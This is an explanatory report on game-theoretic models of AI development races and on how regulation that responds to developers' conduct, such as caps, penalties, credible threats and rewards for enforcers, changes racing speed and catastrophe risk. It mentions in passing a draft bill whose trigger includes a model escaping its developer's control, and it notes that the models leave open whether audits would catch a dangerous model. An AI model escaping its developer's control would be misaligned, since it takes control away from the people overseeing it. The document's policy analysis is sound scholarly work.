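# Endogenous government intervention in AI races: regulation that responds to what developers do

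## What an AI race is, and what it means for regulation to respond to it

An AI race is a competition in which several AI developers, usually companies and sometimes states, each gain by reaching a given level of capability before the others. Researchers model such races to work out how fast the developers will go, how much care they will take, and what a government could do about either. In many of these models, the government makes no decisions. The modeller sets a cap, a tax or a chance of inspection at the start, and the developers adjust to it. With endogenous government intervention, the government watches the race and decides whether to intervene based on what it sees, and the developers know this when they choose their speed.

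A developer races when it builds AI capabilities faster, or with less care, than it would choose to if a rule bound its rivals to the same choice. A company that would keep its present speed under such a rule is not racing, however fast it moves. Pacing means deliberately holding capability development to a slower speed, by agreement, rule or choice.

### Why developers race

Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, but formal models of AI races start with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team can gain ground by dropping safety precautions, and the chance of disaster depends on the precautions the winner has kept. Each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until none gains by cutting further, and by then the chance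 of disaster can be very high.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two motives for racing. A laboratory that arrives earlier improves its odds of winning commercial leadership at its rivals' expense. Its speed also adds to the danger of a catastrophe that would ruin every laboratory, but when three laboratories compete, each takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. Modellers measure this danger as a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard. In Gan's example, a rate that stays at 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 after twelve months, which means that the chance of a catastrophe within the year is roughly 11 percent.

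In Gan's model, three laboratories under a common rule accept another month of delay if it removes at least 0.0025 of cumulative hazard. A laboratory racing on its own account requires about 0.083, some 33 times as much. Of that, 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, 0.005 from the danger to others, and the rest from ordinary impatience. These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research, and the prize's large share follows mostly from that choice. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest for the prize accounts for most of the extra risk from racing. If the chance is 25 percent, the danger to others accounts for slightly more of that risk than the contest does, on average.

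Speed is dangerous in these models largely because safety knowledge takes time to build. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) represents this with a safety threshold, the capability level that current safety knowledge and institutions can handle, which rises steadily over time. The hazard rate is zero while the most advanced developer is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate is positive and can grow with the distance. If developers pause when existing systems are above the threshold, the danger continues until the threshold catches up. For example, if those systems are one unit above it and it rises by half a unit a year, the danger lasts two more years. The game has two firms and no government because the paper studies when firms would slow down on their own. Adding a government raises the question of whether to model it as a player or as part of the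 environment the players face.

### Rain and police

*The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) compares deciding whether to go out without an umbrella when it may rain with deciding whether to speed when the police may be patrolling. The chance of rain is the same whether or not people go out, but the chance of meeting a patrol depends on how people drive, because the police have less reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds. Rain is therefore exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the situation, while patrolling is endogenous, meaning that it results from what the people in the situation do. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating the police like the weather, as a fixed probability, the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who lived as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

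A forecast is enough to plan for the weather, but planning for the police takes game theory because they respond to what drivers do. A game has players, here the drivers and the police. Each player has strategies, which are the actions it can choose. Drivers can speed or keep to the limit, and the police can patrol or stay away. Each player gets a payoff from each outcome, a number for how much the player likes that outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player would gain by changing only its own strategy.

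In Tsebelis's game, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the police always patrol, drivers stop speeding. The police then stop patrolling, drivers speed again, and the police return. In the only equilibrium, drivers speed some of the time and the police patrol some of the time. Suppose a driver gains 1 by speeding on an unwatched road, loses 4 by speeding when a patrol is there, and gets 0 by keeping to the limit. Drivers then do equally well by speeding or keeping to the limit if the police patrol one day in five. Suppose also that the police gain 3 by patrolling when drivers speed and lose 1 by patrolling when nobody does. The police then do equally well by patrolling or staying away if drivers speed a quarter of the time.

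If the driver's loss rises from 4 to 9, drivers still speed a quarter of the time in equilibrium, because that figure depends only on the police's payoffs, which don't include the fine. Instead, the police patrol less, one day in ten rather than one in five. A model of an AI race that treats enforcement as a fixed number could similarly predict that a heavier penalty slows the race, when its lasting effect is that the regulator checks less often.

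The distinction between rain and police carries over to AI, but the finding that penalties have no effect on violations should not be carried over as it stands. Tsebelis allowed that a higher penalty may well reduce violations in the short run, before the police adjust, and an AI race could be over before a regulator has finished adjusting. Bianco also objected, in an exchange published the following year as *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), that the game should be a repeated one. His objection applies to AI because a government deals with the same few developers for years and both sides remember what the other did.

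### Fixed policies, contingent rules and discretion

A slowdown policy is any government measure that slows frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems of the day. Examples include a cap, a pause and a limit on research compute (the computing power used for research). A government can slow road traffic with a sign showing a fixed speed limit, with an electronic sign that lowers the limit when sensors detect dangerous driving, or with an officer who watches the traffic and decides what to do. Discussions of AI policy often do not distinguish between these three approaches.

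A fixed policy is a slowdown policy whose content does not depend on what developers do after the government sets it. In a model, it is an exogenous parameter. People can mistake a fixed policy for a responsive one when it punishes conduct, because punishment looks like a response. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which each participant plays SAFE or UNSAFE. Unsafe participants move faster and save the cost of precautions, but in each round they run a fixed risk of being caught and earning nothing for that round. That risk is the same whether one participant plays UNSAFE or all of them do, and nobody in the model raises it as the race becomes more dangerous, so in Tsebelis's terms the regulator is part of nature rather than a player who responds to the others.

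A contingent rule is one that the government announces in advance and that tightens or loosens with observed conduct, capability or risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, formalize this as an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator caps the scale a technology may reach at each date. A company pays nothing while it stays under the cap and an infinite charge if it goes over, which amounts to a ban. The cap at each date depends on what the regulator has learned by then about the technology's dangers, both from scaling it up and from the passing of time. Two companies that started under the same rule could therefore end up under different caps, because one had scaled up early and revealed a danger.

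The cap therefore depends on what the company does, but before the company makes its first move, the regulator fixes the rule that converts information into a cap. Officials then have nothing left to decide. The company still has to estimate what the evidence will be, but it can use the rule to work out what cap will follow.

Discretionary intervention is action a government decides on after seeing what developers do, without a rule that bound it beforehand. The suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in 2026 is an example. A developer facing this kind of government has to predict its choice, which may be to do nothing. That choice depends on the government's own payoffs, which include the harm it wants to prevent, the cost of intervening and perhaps the growth it would lose. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models AI companies, users and a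 government that all choose their strategies, though not in a race. In the model, governments tend towards inaction as the cost of regulating rises. A race model with a fixed policy could not produce that pattern, because its regulator has no costs and cannot choose inaction.

Regulation is endogenous when it is determined inside the model by developers' conduct and the government's own choices. A contingent rule is only partly endogenous, because developers' conduct determines how strict the regulation becomes, but the modeller or legislator has already decided to regulate. The decision to regulate is part of the game only if the government has its own payoffs and chooses whether to intervene after observing what developers do, which is discretionary intervention. Contingent rules and discretionary intervention can both be called responsive policy, because under both a developer's current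 speed affects the restrictions it later faces.

The line between rules and discretion is less firm than the definitions suggest, because a government can announce a rule and then decline to apply it. If it is free to do that, the rule is only a forecast of what it will choose to do. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore ask which rules are time-consistent, meaning that their maker has no reason to abandon them later, whatever has happened meanwhile. They prove that, among policies with the best worst-case outcome, only the adaptive speed limit is time-consistent. Under such a rule, the government would do the same thing whether it bound itself at the start or decided afresh each time. But the regulator in the proof cares only about society's payoff and loses nothing by enforcing the cap. A real government may want to drop a rule for reasons the model leaves out.

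Discretion also takes time. The response lag is the time from the start of risky conduct to the moment an intervention binds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a simulation game in which companies race ahead and raise concerns that governments must then deal with, unless they act early. In most sessions, the companies progressed faster than the governments could plan for. The designers built the sequence of development followed by concern into the game, so its appearance in play is not a finding. The fact that governments seldom caught up is slightly more informative, but the behavior of players in a game is weak evidence of how real governments would act.

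### Borderline cases

Real measures can be hard to classify. One example is the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission can revise. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", unless shown otherwise, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission must amend this figure when necessary, and the wording on ai-act-law.eu ties amendments to changes in the technical state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The threshold is fixed between amendments, and the power to amend it does not make it a contingent rule, because no formula sets the new number in advance. It is also not much of a response to racing, since amendments depend on the state of technology rather than on any developer's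 behaviour, although a developer that invents a better algorithm does shift the state of the art. The same article also gives the Commission discretion to decide that a particular model has equivalent capabilities even if it falls outside the general test. Strictly, none of this is a slowdown policy unless the duties that follow from the classification hold development back.

When a legislature passes a law in response to an incident, the law's classification depends on the point in time being considered. At the vote, it is a discretionary intervention, because legislators are responding to what happened and no earlier rule obliged them to act. Once it takes effect, it is a fixed policy or a contingent rule for every later developer. A model that begins after the vote will treat the law as exogenous and leave out anything developers did earlier because they expected the law.

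A statute can also delegate discretion. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarises a draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The statute would set the trigger in advance, as in a contingent rule, but the department would still decide whether to go to the judge, and the judge would decide what to order, after looking at the particular case.

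A voluntary pledge made under threat of legislation is the hardest case to classify. On 29 September 2026 the US President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, so it is not a slowdown policy. In Gan's model, even a voluntary pledge to slow down would fail, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

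A threat of legislation can change a company's behavior even if no law passes. For example, a company may keep a pledge because Congress would otherwise pass something harsher. A researcher who counts only laws and orders would miss this intervention. A model can capture it only if the government is a player, because the effect depends on what companies expect the government to do. The threat must also be credible, meaning that the government would still want to carry it out if the company broke its pledge.

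The circumstances of the signing are only weak evidence of such a threat. Tam reports in *United States* that the administration largely favoured voluntary safeguards, and that the bipartisan bills in Congress for mandatory audits, incident reports and shutdown powers had not become law by late November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, though what Congress will do about AI is still unclear. A company considering breaking the pledge now has more reason to worry about how Congress would respond than it had in September.

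## What race models find with no government, or with a fixed slowdown policy

A race model with no government shows how much a slowdown policy could add. The policy adds little if firms slow down by themselves once development becomes dangerous, but it could add a great deal if they keep going at full speed towards a disaster that would ruin them too. Both outcomes occur in Fudenberg and Koh's game, depending mostly on how high the hazard is.

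### Two firms and no government

At every moment, each firm picks a development speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, its maximum. Development costs nothing at any speed. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so it never falls. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A firm that moves at g keeps level with the threshold, and a firm that moves at 1 pulls away from it at a rate of 1 − g. The hazard depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Until then, each firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's.

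Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing this game, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms with equal capabilities advance to the threshold and then follow it at speed g, and if they are a little above it, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed until it draws level, while the leader decides how long to keep advancing before it waits. Both are Markov strategies, meaning that each firm's choices depend only on the current capabilities and threshold. A pair of such strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy from any position the game could reach.

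Suppose the hazard jumps to a constant level as soon as a firm passes the threshold. If two firms that are level both go at full speed, their profits grow at α − β, since each gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. If both keep to the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β). Full speed therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth, but it also brings the hazard. When the hazard is lower than this extra growth, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together. Pacing then cannot last, because either firm could break away at full speed and be sure of earning at least as much as if both had raced. Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium in this case.

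A firm that slows down alone gives up more than one whose rival slows down too, because it loses (1 − g)α of growth from its own progress and gets no relief from a rival's slowdown. If the rival never slows, even a leader, whose pace determines the danger, gains by holding back only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above the higher cutoff, a firm with a lead would rather stay at the threshold for a while, even though its rival is catching up, so only pacing remains an equilibrium.

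One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples falls in the middle range. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard in this example rises with distance from the threshold, so they convert it into an effective hazard of 0.9, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to the firms. By their formulas, two level firms at the threshold each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit if they pace and about 0.345 if they race, so pacing earns both about 16 percent more. But if a firm with a small lead paces until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps going, the firm earns 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to deter it from pacing.

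Threats between the firms do not make pacing possible at lower hazards. When firms can react to the whole history of play, each can threaten to race forever if the other speeds up. If the hazard never exceeds the higher cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing, which is the same condition as before. The threat depends on each firm seeing what the other does, so a delay before rivals learn of internal models makes pacing harder to sustain.

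A high hazard does not guarantee a safe outcome either. Under the pacing strategy, firms still go at full speed from some positions. If the safety threshold is far enough behind the leader, waiting for it to catch up would mean losing growth for a long time while the danger remained, so the leader keeps racing. Faster safety research widens the range in which pacing is an equilibrium. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough hazards even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop.

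The result that shared danger alone can restrain firms is open to dispute. *The Suicide Region* (2025) treats the decision to build as an option that a developer can exercise now or later. It concludes instead that a race stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin privately, and derives how much liability would make waiting worthwhile again. A disaster that hits everyone can restrain a firm only to the extent that the firm's own speed changes the odds of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the leader's speed changes those odds a great deal because the leader alone determines how far the frontier is above the threshold. With a dozen firms close together, no single firm would have that much influence.

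A similar pattern appears when the players are countries. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states think losing control would do little harm compared with losing the race, both race. If they think it would do enough harm, both pause. For some levels of harm in between, either outcome is stable, and the states need to trust each other to reach the better one. In a fourth case, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it. The follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model is less of a threat, because it adds no danger while behind and will pace once it draws level.

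Neither game has a regulator, but we can work out how a fixed cap at speed g would affect Fudenberg and Koh's firms if they start level at the threshold. At low hazard, the cap would make both firms worse off. They would choose full speed even if a rule bound them both to the same choice, so they are not strictly racing, and the case for a cap has to rest on harm to other people. The cap would help the firms most in the middle range, where it would settle what each can expect of the other and give both an outcome that they prefer but may be unable to reach on their own. At high hazard, they could already be pacing without a cap.

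### A common rule for three labs

Gan quantifies the effects of a fixed policy during a takeoff period, which runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research and keeps that share throughout. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. Using a capable model adds hazard every month, and so does training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

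A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them stand to gain. If they avoid one, a single lab wins a commercial prize, and a head start improves a lab's odds. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level. Each lab therefore has the two motives for speed described earlier. It wants to win the prize, and most of the danger it adds falls on the others, which Gan calls the hazard externality.

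Gan then imposes a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximize their combined payoff. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps it win the prize. The share is also chosen with all of the danger in mind, while each racing lab considers only a third of it. Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 5.8 percent.

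The rule cuts capability research from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent, nearly halting it. The cut has to be that deep because compute doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that slows down has more compute at each later stage. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival by only about four months.

Removing either motive alone also slows the labs a great deal. Without the contest for the prize, they would put 0.33 percent of compute into capability research and face a 12 percent probability of catastrophe. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger that its own research adds, they would put in 3.1 percent and face a 33 percent probability. The motives reinforce each other because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every private benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger.

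Most policies that governments discuss are weaker than Gan's common rule, and the model gives results for several of them.

| Policy in Gan's model | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None: three labs race | 75% |
| One lab alone adopts the common rule's research share | 57% |
| Every lab must spend 25% of compute on safety, speed left free | 53.6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 47% |
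| Common rule with no limit on delay | 5.8% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay, and 25% of compute on safety | 4.1% |

The safety mandate is less effective than it could be because the labs respond by doing more capability research. When each lab must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, capability research becomes less dangerous, so the labs raise its share from 50 percent to the remaining 75 percent. The labs also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. If each month of safety work produces a quarter more knowledge, the risk falls from 75 to 66 percent, whereas it would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept their original speed.

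One lab's restraint achieves little because the other two are still competing. When one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals go down only from 50 to 35 percent, and risk falls by 27 percent as much as it would if all three were held to 0.06 percent. Milder restraint does no better. If one lab goes down to 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 65 percent, compared with 40 percent if a rule held all three to 5 percent. With three labs, a small cut by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up.

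This is also why the White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not slow the race in the model. The accord leaves each lab free to choose its research share, so each gains as much from speeding up as it did before signing. Its controls and audits could reduce risk by getting labs to put more effort into safety. Gan uses the 25 percent mandate to indicate how large this effect might be, although the accord requires no such share. Compulsory audits would not slow the race either, since each lab would still choose its own speed. Gan does not model how well the audits work, which leaves open whether auditors would catch a dangerous model in time.

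A government could also remove both motives without capping anything. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, because that research would move everyone's frontier. In the model, the labs then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research to themselves, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

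### How far to trust the numbers

All these figures describe an illustrative scenario. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based its figures on judgment. In the same example, the probability of catastrophe is about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that a year's pause at the start of the takeoff would achieve the same reduction, and uses this to calculate how much safety research helps. The 50 percent research share is also an assumption. Gan therefore assumes, rather than predicts, that labs will race through takeoff in 18 months, and calculates what would happen if a common rule replaced the race.

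The direction of the result depends less on the model's assumptions than its size does. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs settle on the 50 percent share, though they still race if Gan keeps the contest at its original strength.

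The assumption that time makes AI safer matters much more. Slowing down gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new capability level, but it also means spending more months with dangerous systems already in use. If safety research produced no knowledge, only the second effect would remain, and in Gan's calibration even the common rule would not slow the labs down. A government that capped capability research but let safety research stall could therefore make the danger worse.

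Unlike real labs, each lab in this model also picks its research share at the start and cannot change it when a rival pulls ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react at any moment, and sometimes restrain each other as a result. The labs' payoffs also leave out revenue from customers during the takeoff. Gan acknowledges that both limits could change the speed of the race.

### Fixed rules that fail to help

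A cap on compute can slow a race, but it also restricts the resources that firms use for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe if the number of firms is below a critical level, and raises that chance if the number is above it. A cap would therefore make catastrophe more likely when there are few firms and less likely when there are many.

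Each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below the critical number. Above it, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. In an article from the university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. She and her co-authors favor combining measures that limit the number of competitors with support that gives the remaining firms room to work on safety.

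Gan also finds that having more labs in the race makes catastrophe more likely. Two labs would race at 11 percent research with a 53 percent probability of catastrophe, and four at 95 percent research with an 81 percent probability. The two papers differ more on what a single firm can do. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, competitors only partly match a slowdown, and in some markets they speed up. It would be unwise to base policy on one firm's example until someone has shown which kind of market the AI industry is.

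A rule can also lower safety directly, by letting one company rely on another's duty to comply. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a supply chain instead of a race. A general-purpose developer builds a model with some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Before either company acts, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

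In their formulas, if the two companies share revenue equally and face the same costs, each contributes 0.25 units of safety without regulation, so the product ends up at 0.5. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which is less than the companies would achieve on their own. The developer knows that the specialist must deliver 0.4 regardless, so it contributes nothing and saves the expense. The specialist contributes the full 0.4 and stops there, so the rule lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

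In the one-dimensional version of the game, where the companies choose only safety, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They do not model a race, so the result does not transfer directly to competing labs. But Gan's safety mandate has a related problem, since there too a company takes less care elsewhere because of the protection a rule provides.

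By contrast, rules that bind both companies can benefit both. If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. The companies could not have reached this by agreement, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by doing less than it promised, and the developer would have foreseen this. The rule serves as a commitment device, making each company's promise credible to the other. Each company would even pay for the rule, up to the amount it gains.

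This gives AI companies a reason to ask for regulation that would restrict them. Bueno de Mesquita likewise argues that firms in a race may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. The same reasoning fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's game, where both firms prefer pacing but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. But a company's support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule is good. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits, and a company seeking that protection would also ask for regulation.

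### Decisions that the models take as given

If firms want a rule, whether one exists depends partly on what they do, so it no longer makes sense to treat the rule as fixed. Laufer and colleagues set the regulator's minimum from outside the game, but they suggest that regulation might arise naturally among companies that would benefit from it. Neither their model nor Gan's includes the steps by which a government would adopt and keep a rule.

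The first of these steps is deciding whose interests the rule serves. Gan's common rule maximizes the combined payoff of three labs. It leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and the benefits of AI to consumers. A government that counted the deaths of its citizens would presumably want to go even more slowly. One that worried about growth or a rival country might accept the 12-month delay and a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

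Timing matters at least as much. The common rule is in force from the first day of the takeoff period. At full speed, labs need about 15 months to cover the first half of Gan's capability scale and only 3 months to cover the second half, where three quarters of the hazard lies. A government that waited 15 months for clear signs of trouble would have only 3 months left to act, with most of the danger still to come. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, firms that are already far above the safety threshold prefer to keep racing, so they would also resist a late rule more than an early one.

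The right rule depends on facts that nobody can look up. In Gan's model, the best common research share is 0.06 percent of compute if full-speed development carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and 0.72 percent if it carries 25 percent. A regulator that capped compute in the industry described by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors would need to know which side of the critical number the industry was on, or the cap could raise the danger it was meant to reduce. These values are assumptions in the models, but an official has to infer them, largely from what developers do and disclose, and might learn enough along the way to want a different rule.

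Finally, the rule has to last 69 months, almost six years, which is longer than a US presidential term. Throughout that time, each lab would gain by speeding up if it could. Labs in the model obey because they have no alternative, but real companies could lobby for repeal, or keep their chips and research teams ready in case a new administration lifts the cap. How much they slow down in the first year would depend on how long they expected the government to keep the cap in place.

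## The government as a player: threats, credibility and restraint in advance

If developers adjust their speed to how long they expect a policy to last, a model has to include the government's reasons for keeping it, which means giving the government its own payoffs. A small game shows how much this changes. The game is original to this report, and its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

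### Two developers and four policies

Two developers, A and B, each choose between Careful and Race at the same time. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by being careful and 3 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 3 each, although each would get 5 if both were careful.

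Suppose the government charges each developer a fixed fee of 2, whether or not it races. Every payoff in the table falls by 2. A still gains 3 by racing if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival races, so both developers still race.

A fixed cap can do more, but only if it binds, meaning that it holds developers below the speed they would otherwise choose. A binding cap removes the option to race, so only the top left cell remains and each developer gets 5 instead of 3.

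A penalty that falls only on racers also changes what developers choose. Let E be the expected penalty, which is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance that the government imposes it. A lone racer now gets 8 − E, and two racers get 3 − E each. A developer does better by racing against a careful rival only if E is below 3, and against another racer only if E is below 2. Both developers therefore race when E is below 2, and both are careful when it is above 3.

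When E is between 2 and 3, each developer wants to do the opposite of the other. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, where neither chooses at random, exactly one of them races. If E is 2.5, the racer gets 5.5 and the careful developer gets 1, but the careful one doesn't join the race because that would leave it with 0.5. A mid-sized penalty thus gives the lead to whichever developer is willing to incur it. In another equilibrium, each developer races with probability 3 − E. When E is 2.5, each races half the time, so both race in a quarter of cases.

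The government could instead penalize the whole industry whenever anyone races, for example by halting all frontier training after one company's accident. If B races, A bears the penalty whatever it does, so A does better by racing too, getting 3 − E instead of 1 − E. Both racing therefore remains an equilibrium however large E is. If B is careful, A can avoid the penalty by being careful too, which is worthwhile when E is above 3. There are then two pure equilibria, one with both developers careful and one with both racing.

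Which of the two occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other. With E at 4, A does better by being careful only if it thinks the chance that B will race is below one in three. With E at 7, that chance only has to be below two in three. A larger threat makes caution easier to justify but doesn't rule out the race. The shared catastrophe in Fudenberg and Koh's game has a similar effect.

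### When a threat is credible

So far E has been set outside the game. The regulation becomes endogenous if the government decides whether to penalize racers after it has seen them race. Suppose intervening at that point is worth 4 to the government. This may be much less than preventing the race would have been worth, since some of the harm has already happened. Intervening also has a political cost, and the government acts only if that cost is below 4.

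Developers do not know the cost when they choose their speed. If they think it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, they expect the government to act with probability 0.4, and a penalty P has an expected value of 0.4P. Both developers are careful only if 0.4P is above 3, so P must exceed 7.5. If P is between 5 and 7.5, one developer races, and if it is below 5, both do. In a model where the government always carries out its threat, any penalty above 3 would be enough to make both careful.

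An announcement does not change this calculation. The government may declare that it will punish every racer, but if the political cost turns out to be 6, doing so would leave it 2 worse off. Developers who understand this will discount the declaration. If they knew the cost was 6, no penalty would deter them, because they would never expect the government to impose it. A penalty slightly above 3 would deter them both if they knew the cost was 2.

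A credible threat that works does the government little political harm, because the government never has to act on it. With a penalty of 8, the expected penalty is 3.2, both developers are careful, and the government suffers no political harm. A milder penalty of 6 leads to more intervention, because the expected penalty is then 2.4, one developer races, and the government intervenes four times in ten.

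Raising the penalty does not always help, because a harsher penalty may be harder to carry out. Suppose the highest possible political cost is always twice the penalty. With a penalty of 5, the cost lies between 0 and 10, and the government acts with probability 0.4. With a penalty of 10, the cost can be as high as 20, and the probability falls to 0.2. The expected penalty is 2 in both cases, and no increase in the penalty will bring it to 3.

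In that situation, the government has to change its own payoffs. If it gained 8 instead of 4 by acting, and political costs still ranged from 0 to 10, it would act with probability 0.8, and a penalty above 3.75 would be enough. It could also commit to a rule in advance, but this helps only if it would still have reason to follow the rule later.

These results differ from Tsebelis's, in which a heavier fine left the amount of speeding unchanged, because the enforcer acts at a different point in the game. Tsebelis's police pay for patrols before they know whether anyone will speed, so they patrol less when drivers behave well. In the game here, the government acts only after it has seen racing, so good behavior does not weaken the threat. Overseeing AI involves both kinds of enforcement. A government must pay inspectors before it knows what they will find, but it suspends a model, and bears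 the losses from doing so, only afterwards. Heavy penalties are therefore most useful where racing would come to light anyway. Where detecting it takes effort, someone must have a reason to keep making that effort in years when nothing goes wrong.

### Giving regulators a reason to enforce

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, examine what could supply that reason. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy more successful members of their own group instead of working out an equilibrium. The three groups in their model are users, AI companies and regulators. A regulator may be a private audit firm or any other body with interests of its own.

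Each encounter brings together a user, a company and a regulator, one from each group. The user adopts an AI system or refuses it. The company follows the safety rules, at some expense, or ignores them. The regulator pays to enforce the rules or leaves them unenforced. An enforcing regulator fines an unsafe company if the user has adopted its product, at a further cost to the regulator. The regulator receives funding whenever a user adopts AI.

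In this basic version, regulators end up not enforcing the safety rules, however large the fine, because they get the same funding either way and enforcement costs them money. Companies then ignore the rules. Users still adopt unsafe AI if it has some value to them, but refuse AI altogether if it would harm them.

Alalawi and colleagues then add a reward for regulators who catch unsafe companies. In one set of simulations, following the rules costs a company 0.5, the fine is 1.5, enforcement costs a regulator 0.5, and the reward exceeds the cost of imposing the fine by 1.5. Where users keep trusting AI, companies and regulators cycle like Tsebelis's drivers and police. Once companies follow the rules, regulators have no violations to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe companies return.

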